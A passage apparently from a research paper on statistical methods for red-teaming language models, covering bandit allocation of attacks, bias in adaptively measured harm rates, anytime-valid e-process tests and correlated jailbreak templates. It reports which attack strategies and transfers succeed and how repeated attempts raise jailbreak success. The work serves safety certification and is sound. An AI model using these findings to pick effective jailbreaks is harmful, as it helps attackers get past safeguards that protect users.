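Defences can make a ranking of attacks out of date. With the harmful-content detector in place, the attack that had ranked first fell out of the top ten, and feedback raised the success rate within five attempts from 19.0% to 25.4%. When GPT-4o ranked the attacks for each request, using past results and descriptions of how the attacks work, the success rate was 28.0% without feedback and 34.6% with it.

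Zymet and colleagues provide similar evidence from a much larger set of arms. They trained their network on one model and then used it against another without further learning. A network trained on Llama-3-70B succeeded 55.5% of the time against Mistral-7B, almost as often as one trained on Mistral-7B itself (56.7%). A network trained on Mistral-7B succeeded 25.4% of the time against Llama-3-70B, compared with 8.8% for random combination and 45.0% for a network trained on Llama-3-70B. These comparisons somewhat favor the transferred networks, because the averages for networks trained on the target include early attempts, when they had learned little.

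A developer testing a new version of a model should therefore probably start with the attacks that worked on the previous version. Feedback is most useful for noticing when new safeguards have changed which attacks work.

### What a search can settle

Showing that one listed category exceeds the threshold settles the release question, and a search can sometimes do this in very few attempts. If a category's harm rate were 1%, the chance that the first two attempts would both be harmful is only one in 10,000. For a category with a harm rate of 5%, the formula Kaufmann and colleagues derived for failing models implies that a search needs at least about 64 attempts on average.

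This reasoning applies only if the attempts are ordinary draws from a listed category. Finding a successful combination among 672 million shows that a working attack exists, but the category containing that combination may still have a harm rate below 1%.

An unsuccessful search is harder to interpret because it may have neglected some categories. After the probing stage against Llama 3.1 8B, Thompson sampling in RedTWIZ never used two of the seven strategies, one of which had succeeded 89% of the time when all strategies got equal turns. An attacker loses little by ignoring one good strategy when others work about as well, but a certificate at a 1% threshold requires at least 299 attempts in each category.

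UCB covers the arms more evenly, so Horal and colleagues chose it to allocate attack strategies in the contest. At low harm rates, it can spread attempts too evenly. With their settings, the bonus for a category with 2,000 of 20,000 attempts is about 14 percentage points, while the harm rates in the running example differ by only 0.6 points. UCB would therefore give about 2,150 attempts to the 0.8% category, which needs about 14,000, and 1,980 to each of the others.

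### Averages within a category

Choosing attempts in the light of earlier results also distorts the measured harm rates. Suppose a tester makes one attempt in a category and makes a second only if the first was harmful. If the true harm rate is p = 10%, the possible results are:

| First attempt | Second attempt | Probability | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | None | 1 − p = 90% | 0% |
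| Harmful | Harmless | p(1 − p) = 9% | 50% |
| Harmful | Harmful | p² = 1% | 100% |

The expected measured rate is

p(1 − p)/2 + p² = p(1 + p)/2 = 5.5%,

little more than half the true rate. A harmful first result gets a second attempt that will probably bring the average down, but a harmless one gets no second attempt that could bring it up.

The total counts do not have this bias. In 1,000 repetitions, the tester would expect to make 1,100 attempts and see 110 harmful outputs, which is exactly 10%. The bias appears when the tester calculates a rate for each repetition, because the repetitions with low rates are also the short ones. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, express this as

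bias = −Cov(μ̂, N) / E[N],

where μ̂ is the measured rate, N is the number of attempts in the category, and E[N] is its expected value. Here the covariance is 0.0495 and E[N] is 1.1, which gives a bias of −4.5 percentage points.

Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, prove a general result for a fixed total number of attempts. The expected average of each arm is never above its true mean if the rule for choosing arms meets two conditions:

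- **Exploit:** If the rule would choose an arm, it would still choose that arm if its average were higher, with the same number of attempts and the same results elsewhere.
- **Independence of irrelevant options:** When the rule does not choose an arm, that arm's results do not affect which other arm it chooses.

The bias disappears only if the number of attempts in a category does not depend on that category's results. Common forms of UCB, ε-greedy and Thompson sampling meet both conditions for downward bias, so each category tends to look safer than it is. APT meets the first condition, that a higher observed rate makes the algorithm more likely to return to a category, only while that rate is below the threshold. Above the threshold, a higher rate makes APT less likely to return to the category.

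With many attempts, the average bias can be tiny and still matter. Suppose a category's harm rate is exactly at the 1% threshold, and the tester stops after 299 attempts if all are harmless and otherwise continues to 2,000. The expected measured rate is 0.96%, close to the truth, but in 5% of runs all 299 attempts are harmless. If the tester passes the category either for 299 harmless attempts or for 12 or fewer harmful outputs in 2,000 attempts, the chance of wrongly passing it is about 8%, although either rule alone would limit that chance to 5%.

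Other kinds of adaptive choice raise the average measured harm rate. Shin and colleagues show that stopping early because results look harmful does this. For example, if a tester attacks a category with a true harm rate of 1% until the first harmful output, the expected measured rate is 4.7%. Reporting whichever category looks worst also biases its rate upwards, which is known as the winner's curse.

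Shin and colleagues can guarantee the direction of each bias only when the other choices do not depend on the results. If a search uses its results to choose its attempts, when to stop and which category to report, the bias could go in either direction. *On the bias, risk and consistency of sample means in multi-armed bandits* (2019), by the same researchers, gives conditions under which an arm's average still converges to its true mean.

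### The pooled success rate

A search's reported success rate is usually pooled over all its attempts, which tends to overestimate the average across categories. A bandit makes most of its attempts in the categories where attacks work best, so those categories count for more in the pooled rate.

The pooled rate can be too high even when every category's own average is too low. For example, if two categories have harm rates of 50% and 10%, a tester might attack each once and then make a third attempt in whichever did better, choosing the 50% category if they tie. By a formula from Nie and colleagues, the expected averages are 48.75% and 7.75%, both below the true rates. The expected pooled rate is 36%, above the 30% expected from attacking both categories equally, because 95% of third attempts go to the 50% category.

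Chouldechova and colleagues treat a measured success rate as an estimate tied to a particular way of attacking. By this reasoning, the 70.5% from RedTWIZ can be a fair estimate of how often its planner succeeds against Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 after 200 probing conversations. A defender may well want that figure, but it doesn't estimate the harm rate of any one strategy or of a mix chosen in advance. Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026) similarly warn in *CART* that the failure rates discovered by their system, which uses Thompson sampling to choose among risk categories, do not estimate how common failures are in deployment.

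A tester can get unbiased harm rates from a search by making two attempts at each step, using one result to guide the search and holding out the other to estimate the rate. Nie and colleagues point out that the held-out results are independent of the selection process, so their average is unbiased. The Clopper-Pearson test is also valid for these results, provided they do not influence when testing stops. Holding out half the budget would leave only 10,000 of the 20,000 attempts to support a certificate. Nie and colleagues also propose a statistical correction that uses all the results and left at most 18% of the original bias in their main simulations. The correction requires exact knowledge of the selection rule and added randomness in the choices, and it does not limit the chance of a false release. Tests designed to stay valid under adaptive choice can provide that limit without holding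 out any attempts.

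## Evidence that stays valid under adaptive choice and early stopping

The Clopper-Pearson test loses its guarantee when the results determine how many attempts a category gets. This happens when a bandit allocates the attempts, or when a tester stops as soon as the results look good enough. A test that updates the evidence after each attempt can keep its error limit in both cases.

### Repeated looks at a p-value

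In this setting, a p-value is the probability that a category whose harm rate is exactly at the threshold would produce no more harmful outputs than the tester has seen. Passing a category when its p-value is at most 5% is equivalent to using the Clopper-Pearson test.

Now suppose the tester recalculates the p-value after every attempt and stops at the first pass. A category with a harm rate of exactly 1% passes at attempt 299 if it has produced no harmful output, which happens 5% of the time. Otherwise, it can still pass at attempt 473 if it has produced only one harmful output, or at attempt 628 if it has produced only two. By attempt 628 it has passed in about 9% of runs, and that share keeps rising as testing continues.

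Medical statisticians met this problem in clinical trials, where doctors want to stop early if a treatment clearly works. *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis* lists the chance of at least one false positive when researchers repeatedly test a useless treatment at the 5% level. The chance is 8% with two looks, 14% with five, 25% with 20 and 37% with 100. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* gives 53% for 1,000 looks. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) explains that a researcher with no limit on the number of looks is typically certain to find a false positive eventually.

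### A running likelihood ratio

The tester can instead keep a running total of evidence that a category is below the threshold. The evidence starts at 1. Each attempt multiplies it by the probability of the result at some lower harm rate q, called the alternative, divided by the probability of the same result at the threshold τ. With τ = 1% and q = 0.2%, the multipliers are

- harmless output: (1 − q)/(1 − τ) = 0.998/0.99 ≈ 1.0081
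- harmful output: q/τ = 0.2

On a logarithmic scale, these are the same gain (0.00805) and loss (1.609) as in the KL calculation for a 0.2% category. The tester clears the category as soon as the evidence reaches 20 (1 divided by the 5% error limit), which is ln 20 = 2.996 on the logarithmic scale. This takes 373 attempts if there are no harmful outputs, and about 200 more for each harmful output.

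The next table compares these requirements with those of the Clopper-Pearson test.

| Harmful outputs | Attempts to pass, number fixed in advance | Attempts to pass, running evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 373 |
| 1 | 473 | 574 |
| 2 | 628 | 775 |
| 5 | 1,049 | 1,378 |

A tester using the middle column has to choose one row before starting. The numbers in the right-hand column are higher because the tester can use any row without choosing in advance. The size of the increase depends on the alternative. With q = 0, the evidence reaches 20 after 299 harmless outputs, just as in the fixed test, but a single harmful output multiplies it by zero and it stays there. The other 74 attempts are therefore needed to let the tester continue after a harmful output.

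Stopping early reduces the average number of attempts. With early stopping, a category with a true harm rate of 0.2% clears at attempt 373 in 47% of runs, needs about 623 attempts on average, and clears eventually in almost every run. The fixed test needs 1,049 attempts every time to give the same category a 98% chance of passing.

### Why the error limit holds

Let h be the conditional harm rate, the probability that the next attempt in the category is harmful given everything observed so far. The expected multiplier for that attempt is

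(1 − h) × (1 − q)/(1 − τ) + h × q/τ.

If h equals τ, this simplifies to (1 − q) + q = 1. If h is higher, the smaller multiplier gets more weight, so the expected multiplier is below 1. So if a category's conditional harm rate is at least 1% at every attempt, the expected value of the evidence never exceeds its starting value of 1.

Ville's inequality, published in 1939, turns this into a limit on error. Suppose the tester stops when the evidence reaches 20 or after some maximum number of attempts, whichever comes first. Stopping has the same effect as multiplying by 1 from then on, so the expected evidence at the end is still at most 1. Let P be the probability that the evidence reaches 20. Because evidence is never negative, its expected value is at least 20 × P, so P is at most 5%. This limit doesn't depend on the maximum number of attempts, so it holds however long testing lasts.

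A running measure with this property is called an e-process. By definition, if the hypothesis under test is true, its expected value is at most 1 no matter when the tester stops. Unlike the error bounds for APT and APGAI, the 5% limit is close to the actual probability. For a category with a harm rate of exactly 1%, the chance that the evidence ever reaches 20 is between 4.9% and 5%.

The proof does not require independent attempts, a fixed sampling plan or a fixed stopping time. Any bandit can choose the next category, because an attempt in one category leaves the evidence for the others unchanged. Adaptive sampling still distorts a category's average harm rate, but the test doesn't use that average. *agent-risk* (2026), which describes a method for assessing changes to AI agents, limits false certification by assuming only that the conditional harm probability is at or above the harm limit,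 but its calculations of power and expected length assume independent results with a constant rate. In the running example, the 5% limit on false certification still holds without independence, but the average of 623 attempts may no longer hold.

The condition on h is stronger than requiring an average harm rate of 1%, and the difference matters when attempts are correlated or harm rates change. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) gives an extreme case in which a single coin toss decides every result, and the test wrongly certifies the system half the time.

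The tester must also choose the alternative for each attempt before seeing its result, and must count every attempt. They cannot reset the evidence to 1 after a bad start, since each reset would give a failing category another chance to pass. The decision to stop can depend on anything seen so far, but *The Anytime-Valid Logrank Test* (2020) notes that it cannot depend on future data.

### Combining ten categories

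The tester keeps separate evidence for each of the ten categories and releases the model once the evidence for every category has reached 20. Each category can use the full 5% limit, as in a test with fixed numbers of attempts, because a false release requires wrongly clearing every failing category. With e-processes, this remains true when the tester moves attempts between categories in response to results, because doing so can't raise a failing category's chance of reaching 20 above 5%.

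The ten categories don't all have to be at 20 at the same time. The limit covers the chance that a failing category's evidence ever reaches 20, so the tester can clear a category, stop attacking it and use the remaining attempts elsewhere. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, the software certified a simulated system, then received 340 consecutive failures and kept the certificate in force. This is correct error control, but it would be a bad way to manage a release, because such a run of failures is overwhelming evidence that something is wrong. A developer can always withdraw a clearance, since doing so can only reduce the chance of a false release.

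Failing a model does need a correction, because an error in any category can fail a safe model. To show that a category is above the threshold, the tester can use an alternative harm rate of, say, 2%. A harmful output then doubles the evidence, and a harmless one multiplies it by about 0.99. Suppose the tester fails the model when the evidence for any category reaches 20. If the model has ten independent categories just under the threshold, the risk of wrongly failing it could approach 40%.

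Requiring evidence of 200 in a single category brings the total risk back to at most 5%. For a category with a true harm rate of 2%, this adds about 590 attempts on average. A slightly better rule is to average the evidence from the ten categories and fail the model when the average reaches 20. If every category is safe, each of the ten values has an expected value of at most 1, so their average does too. One category at 200 triggers this rule, but several moderately suspicious categories can also trigger it together.

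Averaging evidence across categories could pass an unsafe model, because the evidence from nine safe categories would grow without limit and keep the average high even if there were no evidence that the tenth was safe.

A developer may not need a strict limit on wrongly failing a model, since the limit on wrongly releasing one doesn't depend on it. A tester could use a looser standard for failing a model, or report it as unresolved when it looks bad.

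### Betting on the next attempt

The alternative of 0.2% works well for nine of the ten categories in the running example but poorly for the tenth, whose true harm rate is 0.8%. When the true rate is above about 0.5%, harmful outputs reduce the evidence faster than harmless ones build it up, so the tenth category would clear only about 14% of the time, however many attempts it received.

With a milder alternative of 0.8%, the same category clears after about 13,800 attempts on average, but the easy categories need about 1,900 attempts each instead of 623.

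Statisticians often describe this choice as a bet. The tester starts with one unit of money and, before each attempt, bets a fixed share of it that the output will be harmless. The odds are fair if the harm rate is exactly 1%, so a winning bet earns 1/99 of the stake. Betting 80% of the money gives a gain of 0.81% after a harmless output and a loss of 80% after a harmful one, matching the multipliers for q = 0.2%. Betting 20% corresponds to q = 0.8%, and in general the alternative q corresponds to betting a share 1 − q/τ of the money.

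In a category that fails the standard, every such bet is fair or unfavourable, so no way of choosing the stakes makes a profit on average. The tester can therefore use earlier results to set the stake before each attempt without weakening the error limit.

*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* checks this by simulation. Its test certifies that a system's success rate is above 80%, and the paper ran it on 8,000 simulated systems with a true success rate of exactly 80%, using 500 tasks for each. Across six bet sizes, the highest rate of false certificates was 4.71%. The paper also concludes that a badly chosen bet can make certification take 28 times as long. But it measured those times on the false certificates in the same simulations, so they do not show how long it would take to certify a system that is actually above 80%.

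Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *E-valuator*, explain which bet is best. The logarithm of the evidence grows fastest on average when the alternative is the true distribution of results. In red-teaming, that means setting q to the category's true harm rate μ, and the average growth per attempt is then KL(μ, τ). The average number of attempts is about

ln(1/α) / KL(μ, τ),

where α is the error limit. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) proves a lower bound of the same form for tests that decide whether to accept an update to a model. Better betting can therefore reach this average but not avoid the cost of a small gap.

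The tester doesn't know the true harm rate, but can learn it while testing. Cho and colleagues use the rate observed so far as the alternative and cap the share of money at risk. They prove that the growth rate approaches the KL divergence as attempts accumulate, provided the cap is loose enough for the arm's true mean. The cap is essential for rare harms because the observed rate is zero until the first harmful output, so without a cap the tester would bet all the money and lose it when that output appeared.

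With a cap of 80%, their rule behaves like the 0.2% alternative until the observed rate rises above 0.2%, and then it bets less. If the tenth attempt in a category is harmful, the tester loses 80% of the money and stops betting because the observed rate is now 10%. Betting resumes only after more than 100 attempts in total, when the observed rate has fallen below 1%. A good category can therefore recover, whereas under APT an early harmful output could mean that the category gets no more attempts.

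The tester can also divide the money between several fixed bets and never move it. If half follows the 0.2% alternative and half the 0.8% alternative, the total is always at least half of what all the money would have become on the better bet. The logarithm of the total is therefore at most ln 2 ≈ 0.69 lower than it would have been with the better bet alone.

| Bet | Harmless outputs in a row to clear | Average attempts at 0.2% | Average attempts at 0.8% |
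|---|---|---|---|
| q = 0.2% | 373 | 623 | Usually never clears |
| q = 0.8% | 1,485 | 1,900 | 13,800 |
| Half on each | 451 | At most 770 | At most 17,000 |

Dividing the money has little downside in the easy categories and avoids staking all of it on a hopeless bet in the hard one. It also requires no estimate of the harm rate, so it is easy to write down before testing begins.

### Confidence sequences

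The same method can produce an upper limit on the harm rate that stays valid throughout testing. The tester runs an e-process against every possible harm rate, not just 1%, and rules out each rate whose e-process reaches 20. The remaining rates form a confidence sequence, which the tester updates after every attempt, and the largest of them is the upper limit. The tester wrongly rules out the true rate only if its own e-process reaches 20, which has at most a 5% chance of ever happening. The sequence therefore contains the true rate at every point in the test with probability at least 95%.

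If the tester bets 80% of the money against each value of m and a category produces four harmful outputs in 2,000 attempts, the upper limit is about 0.59%, compared with 0.46% for a Clopper-Pearson limit at a number of attempts fixed in advance. If all 2,000 outputs are harmless, the limits are 0.19% and 0.15%, respectively. A developer who wants to publish a harm rate as well as a verdict can therefore monitor it continuously with relatively little loss of precision.

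A tester can also divide 1 by the highest evidence so far to get a p-value that is safe to check at any time. For example, a category whose highest evidence so far is 20 has a p-value of 5%. *Always Valid Inference* (2015) calls this an always valid p-value, a tool for online experiments in which companies watch the results as they arrive.

### When the budget runs out

If the attack budget runs out before every category reaches 20, the model remains unresolved, and the 5% limit on false release still holds. *The Anytime-Valid Logrank Test* makes the same point about medical trials in which researchers run out of patients or money.

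*Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) builds a drug approval process on this principle. The developer runs a series of trials and chooses the size of each after seeing the results of the last. The regulator multiplies the evidence from all the trials and approves the drug as soon as the combined evidence reaches a preset level. If it hasn't by the final round, the process ends without approval. Applied to harmless outputs at a 1% threshold, the paper's formula is equivalent to a fixed alternative of 0.37%, and a category would clear after 473 harmless outputs in a row.

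If the result is unresolved and the developer later funds another 5,000 attempts, the tester can continue from the existing evidence, provided the model and the attack procedure are the same. By contrast, extending a Clopper-Pearson test because it narrowly failed invalidates its 5% error guarantee.

With the ideal bet in each category, the running example needs about 19,400 attempts on average, compared with about 124,000 under Kaufmann and colleagues' stopping rule. The lower figure is barely within the budget of 20,000, and it assumes that the tester knows each harm rate in advance. The test could therefore realistically end unresolved, even though the model meets the standard.

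### Sequential evaluation of language models

Researchers have begun to use e-processes to shorten ordinary model evaluations. *CELEUS* (2026) estimates a model's average score on a large pool of questions while checking as few answers as possible. A smaller model first predicts how the main model will do on each question. CELEUS is more likely to check the questions whose results seem most uncertain, and it corrects for this uneven sampling by giving more weight to results from questions it was unlikely to choose. It uses the corrected results to compute a confidence sequence and stops checking when the interval is narrow enough.

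CELEUS needed 54–62% fewer checked answers than a standard e-process with random sampling to reach an interval 5 percentage points wide on three benchmarks. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the median number of checked answers fell from 8,144 to 3,242. The reduction was 29% on an open-ended test of toxic text, and even that figure may be too high, because the researchers chose one of the method's settings after trying five values on the same data.

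The experiments also show that, without anytime-valid methods, an interval can miss the true value more often than its stated limit allows. Cer-Eval, an earlier system, uses the same results to group the questions and to calculate its interval. In a simulation designed to expose this problem, its interval missed the true value 16.1% of the time, although its stated limit was 5%. CELEUS's interval missed it 2.1% of the time.

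CELEUS would be less useful for certifying a low harm rate. In the main experiments, it used the model's responses to the entire pool to choose which ones to check. It therefore reduces the number of responses that must be judged but not the number that must be generated, which would help a red team whose main cost is human review but not one with a fixed number of attempts.

The CELEUS guarantee also depends on the size of the pool. To generalize beyond the pool, CELEUS assumes that the prompts are independent draws from the population of interest, and it widens the interval in case the pool is unrepresentative. With 20,000 prompts and the paper's settings, this adds about 1.05 percentage points on each side, so the upper limit would exceed 1% even if the tester checked every response and found no harm. The added width comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which is as loose here as it is in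 the bandit bounds.

*Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026) uses the records of earlier models to predict which questions a new model will answer correctly. Bad predictions widen the confidence sequence but do not invalidate it. Hsu and Shekhar compared several rules for choosing the next question on synthetic benchmarks, assuming independent results across questions, and found that none was best everywhere. Choosing at random was often competitive and sometimes beat the adaptive rules.

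Their analysis suggests this happens because a question's result must be weighted heavily if the rule rarely chooses that question. The tester then has to keep every bet small to avoid going bankrupt on a single result. Red-teamers can avoid this by drawing attempts at random within each category and using adaptive choice only to divide attempts between categories, because a separate e-process for each category needs no such weights.

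Bayesian stopping rules can save as much testing but offer a different kind of assurance. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes optstop, a tool from the UK AI Security Institute that stops testing once an estimate is precise enough or has stopped improving. In nine validation tests, it removed 57–97% of the planned trials, and its scores differed from the full results by 0.6 percentage points on average. It assumes that the order of results within each group carries no information, and it does not set a limit on the chance of a false release.

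By default, optstop's target interval is 5 points wide, narrowing to 1 point when the estimated rate is below 1%. An interval from 0.3% to 1.2% would meet the narrower target without showing whether the category's rate is below a 1% threshold. None of the nine validation tests triggered the narrower target, because their lowest success rate was about 5%. The reported savings are therefore weak evidence of how much testing is needed to certify a harm rate near 1%.

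## Correlated attempts

Sixty paraphrases of one jailbreak are less informative than sixty different jailbreaks, because the paraphrases tend to succeed or fail together. A tester who counts them as sixty independent attempts will overestimate how much evidence they provide. The Clopper-Pearson test assumes independence. The e-process requires only a constraint on the conditional harm rate, but correlation can violate that constraint too.

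### Sources of correlation

Attempts are correlated when they share something that affects whether they succeed:

- A program generates many attacks from one template by changing the request or the wording.
- A tester draws several responses to the same prompt.
- Every turn in a conversation depends on the turns before it.
- One person's attacks reflect that person's habits, and people paid by the task have a reason to reuse a template that is quick to fill in.
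- Several testers or attack programs follow the same instructions.

Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of shared instructions in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*. They adapted five published sets of instructions to different harms, gave them all to the same attacker model, and scored 20,812 attacks on five open models. Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included examples and 14.4% when they did not. Other differences between the five sets may explain part of that gap.

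### The design effect

Suppose attempts come in clusters of m, such as m paraphrases of one template. The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the share of the total variance in results that comes from differences between clusters. It is 0 if every cluster has the same harm rate, and 1 if attempts in the same cluster always have the same result. Correlation multiplies the variance of the measured harm rate by

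1 + (m − 1)ρ,

which is called the design effect. The statistician Leslie Kish described it for surveys in 1965, and *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) applies it to language models. Dividing the number of attempts by the design effect gives the effective sample size.

Kaur works out the case of 25 attempts per cluster and ρ = 0.1. The design effect is 3.4, so the effective sample size is about 29% of the nominal one, and 2,000 attempts are equivalent to about 590 independent ones. Adding attempts to the same clusters soon helps very little, because a cluster is never equivalent to more than 1/ρ independent attempts, or ten here.

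Measured correlations can be higher. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models name in their answers, collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts. The correlation within prompts was 0.258, so the 2,400 answers gave only as much information as 407 independent ones. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) repeated an automated attack on 100 harmful requests against Vicuna-7B, an older and weakly protected model. Results from two separate runs had a correlation of 0.62, mostly because some requests are easier to get answered than others. At that correlation, rerunning the attack on one request any number of times gives no more information than 1.6 independent runs. Neither study involved harm rates near 1%, where the correlation could be quite different.

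Even a tiny correlation matters when clusters are large. In Feffer and colleagues' experiment, the differences between instruction sets that their model did not explain imply a correlation of only about 0.003. But each set produced about 4,200 attacks, so the design effect is about 13.

Timm and colleagues estimate redundancy from how attacks are built instead of from their results. They score the similarity of two jailbreaks as the number of components the two share divided by the number that appear in either, excluding components common to all the jailbreaks. If every pair has the same similarity and every jailbreak has equal weight, their effective sample size reduces to Kish's formula with similarity in place of ρ. A tester can calculate similarity before making any attempts, but jailbreaks with the same components do not necessarily succeed together.

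### A template family that usually never works

Suppose a category contains many template families. One family in ten works against the model, with a harm rate of 10%, and the others never work. The category's average harm rate is 1%, so it fails the standard. If a tester picks one family at random and draws all 299 attempts from it, the chance of a clean run is

0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9²⁹⁹ ≈ 90%.

With independent attempts at the same average rate, it would be 5%. The correlation in this example is 0.09, slightly less than in Kaur's.

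A tempting correction is to put the effective sample size into the exact binomial formula. Kaur calls this a first-order heuristic and recommends the beta-binomial model, which gives each cluster its own harm rate, drawn from a beta distribution with parameters α and β. The average rate is α/(α + β), the correlation is 1/(α + β + 1), and the chance that m attempts in one cluster are all harmless is

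B(α, β + m) / B(α, β),

where B is the beta function. Setting α = 0.1 and β = 9.9 gives the same average and correlation as the template families. The table shows the chance that 300 attempts are all harmless, by the number of families they come from.

| Families × attempts in each | Effective sample size | True chance for the template families | Beta-binomial | Binomial with effective sample size |
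|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 × 1 | 300 | 4.9% | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| 60 × 5 | 220 | 8.1% | 7.8% | 11% |
| 12 × 25 | 94 | 31% | 21% | 39% |
| 1 × 300 | 11 | 90% | 71% | 90% |

The columns differ, despite using the same average and correlation, because the chance of a clean run depends on the whole distribution of harm rates across families. The effective sample size matches only the variance. It is also usually a fraction, whereas the Clopper-Pearson test needs a whole number of independent attempts. The beta-binomial is a proper probability model, but it understates the risk here because no beta distribution gives nine families in ten a harm rate of exactly zero.

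Clustered standard errors, described in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), add the observed covariances within clusters to the usual variance, without assuming a particular distribution. They are useless after a run with no harmful responses, because every score then equals the average and the estimated standard error is zero, however few attack families the tester has tried.

### Why the e-process theorem still holds

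The e-process with an alternative of 0.2% clears a category after 373 harmless outputs in a row. If all the outputs come from one randomly chosen family, it will clear this failing category about 90% of the time, which seems to contradict its 5% limit.

The theorem requires the conditional harm rate to be at least 1% at every attempt. Here it is exactly 1% before the first attempt, but each harmless output makes it less likely that the family works. After s harmless outputs, the conditional harm rate is

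0.1 × (0.1 × 0.9ˢ) / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9ˢ).

This is 0.91% after one harmless output, 0.37% after ten and 0.006% after fifty. The condition fails from the second attempt on, so the theorem's guarantee does not cover this test.

The evidence is sound for the chosen family, which is harmless in nine cases out of ten. Applying it to the rest of the category is a mistake, because the tester never sampled the other families.

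### Making the family the unit of analysis

The simplest fix is to choose a new family at random for every attempt. Each attempt then has a 10% chance of coming from a working family and a 1% chance of being harmful, whatever the earlier results were. The 5% limits of the e-process and the Clopper-Pearson test both hold again.

This also works with a fixed list of templates, provided that every draw is from the full list, so templates can repeat. The certificate then covers the average over that list. The problem returns if the tester works through the list one template at a time and stops early. If one person wrote all the templates, random draws from the list cannot measure how well other people's templates would do.

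Sometimes a new family takes a lot of work, and the tester wants several attempts from each. The family then becomes the unit of analysis, with a score Y equal to its share of harmful outputs. For a threshold τ and an alternative q, each family multiplies the evidence by

(1 − Y)(1 − q)/(1 − τ) + Y × q/τ.

If the tester draws families at random and the category's average harm rate is at least τ, the expected multiplier is at most 1, however strongly the attempts within a family are correlated.

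With τ = 1% and q = 0.2%, a clean family multiplies the evidence by 1.0081 whether it contains one attempt or 25, so clearing a category takes at least 373 families. Extra attempts in a family reduce the effect of a harmful output. One harmful output in a family of 25 lowers the evidence by 2.4%, which three clean families restore. If the family contained only the harmful attempt, recovery would take about 200 clean families.

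A test that requires a fixed number of clean families needs 299 of them, however many attempts each contains. In the template example, 31 families of 25 attempts would be enough, but the tester cannot rely on that without knowing how harm rates vary between families. If one family in a hundred always worked and the rest never did, a random family would be clean 99% of the time, however often the tester tried it.

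*GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, takes two rules about clustering from the statistical literature. The first is that the way the researcher sampled the data determines how to cluster it, so finding some correlation is not enough to justify a choice of clusters. The second is that clustered standard errors tend to be too small with fewer than about 50 clusters, so a dozen templates are too few even when there are harmful outputs to analyse.

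### Prompts and responses in the Claude 2 model card

The Claude 2 model card, from July 2023, is an early example of an unclear unit, because it counts bad prompts although the testers sampled five responses to each. Kaur points out that the card also describes one flagged case as going wrong in about half of its responses, which describes correlation in words.

The 1,640 responses to its 328 prompts were therefore equivalent to between 328 and 1,640 independent ones. With the correlation from *Who Gets Named*, they would be equivalent to about 810. Kaur's interval for the card is valid for prompts but not for responses, which are what users receive. Also publishing the number of bad responses and the correlation between responses to the same prompt would have removed the ambiguity.

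### Success over repeated attempts

A model can meet a 1% standard for single attempts and still produce a harmful response for an attacker who keeps trying, as the earlier example of 392 responses showed. That calculation gives every attempt the same chance of success. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) note in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that this need not be true when requests differ in difficulty.

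The table shows how much those differences matter. In every row, the average harm rate for a single attempt is 1%. The other columns give the share of requests on which an attacker succeeds at least once.

| Harm rates across requests | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| Beta distribution, α = 1, β = 99 | 1% | 9.2% | 50% | 91% |
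| Beta distribution, α = 0.1, β = 9.9 | 1% | 7.0% | 22% | 37% |
| 10% for one request in ten, otherwise 0 | 1% | 6.5% | 10% | 10% |

Strong correlation misleads the tester but also limits an attacker who keeps repeating the same request. An attacker who can switch requests does better. In the last row, an attacker who made 100 attempts, each on a different request, would succeed at least once 63% of the time.

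Chouldechova and colleagues saw the same effect on Llama 2. Raising the temperature, which makes responses more random, left the success rate for single responses at around 20% except at the highest settings. But it raised the success rate over 49 responses, because more prompts moved from a near-zero chance of success to a small one.

In January 2026, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, introduced SABER, a method for predicting success over many attempts from a smaller number. It assumes that harm rates follow a beta distribution across requests and estimates α and β from the results. For large N, the share of requests that yield to at least one of N attempts is then approximately

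1 − [Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)] × N^(−α),

where Γ is the gamma function. The share of requests still holding out shrinks in proportion to N^(−α), so it falls faster when α is larger.

The SABER experiments covered three attacks on two models, using 159 requests and two judges. From 100 attempts per request, SABER predicted the success rate over 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. A simpler method, which assumes that each request's observed success rate is its true rate, was off by 12.04 points because it assumes an attack can never succeed on a request where it hasn't yet. The ranking of the attacks also changed with the number of attempts. On GPT-4.1-mini, randomly altering letters and capitalization worked less often than a trained attack model on the first attempt, but it was ahead by the fifteenth.

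These predictions are not a basis for a certificate. The lowest success rate over 1,000 attempts in the main results was 72%, so the method had many successes to fit, whereas a clean test has none. The beta distribution can also be wrong. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) tried a version that allows some requests never to succeed, but that version didn't fit either, because some requests succeeded on nearly every draw and many others rarely or never did. The paper therefore makes no prediction beyond the 100 attempts in its data. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) combines several beta distributions, which could represent such groups, but estimating them still requires enough harmful outputs.

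A guarantee that doesn't depend on the distribution takes many attempts. Success within N attempts on a request can be up to N times as likely as success on a single attempt. To keep the probability of success within 100 attempts below 1%, a developer would need a single-attempt rate below 0.01%, which takes 29,956 clean attempts to establish. Alternatively, the tester could count 100 attempts on one random request as a single trial, and would then need 299 clean trials, or 29,900 attempts. Either plan exceeds the whole budget of 20,000 attempts for one category alone.

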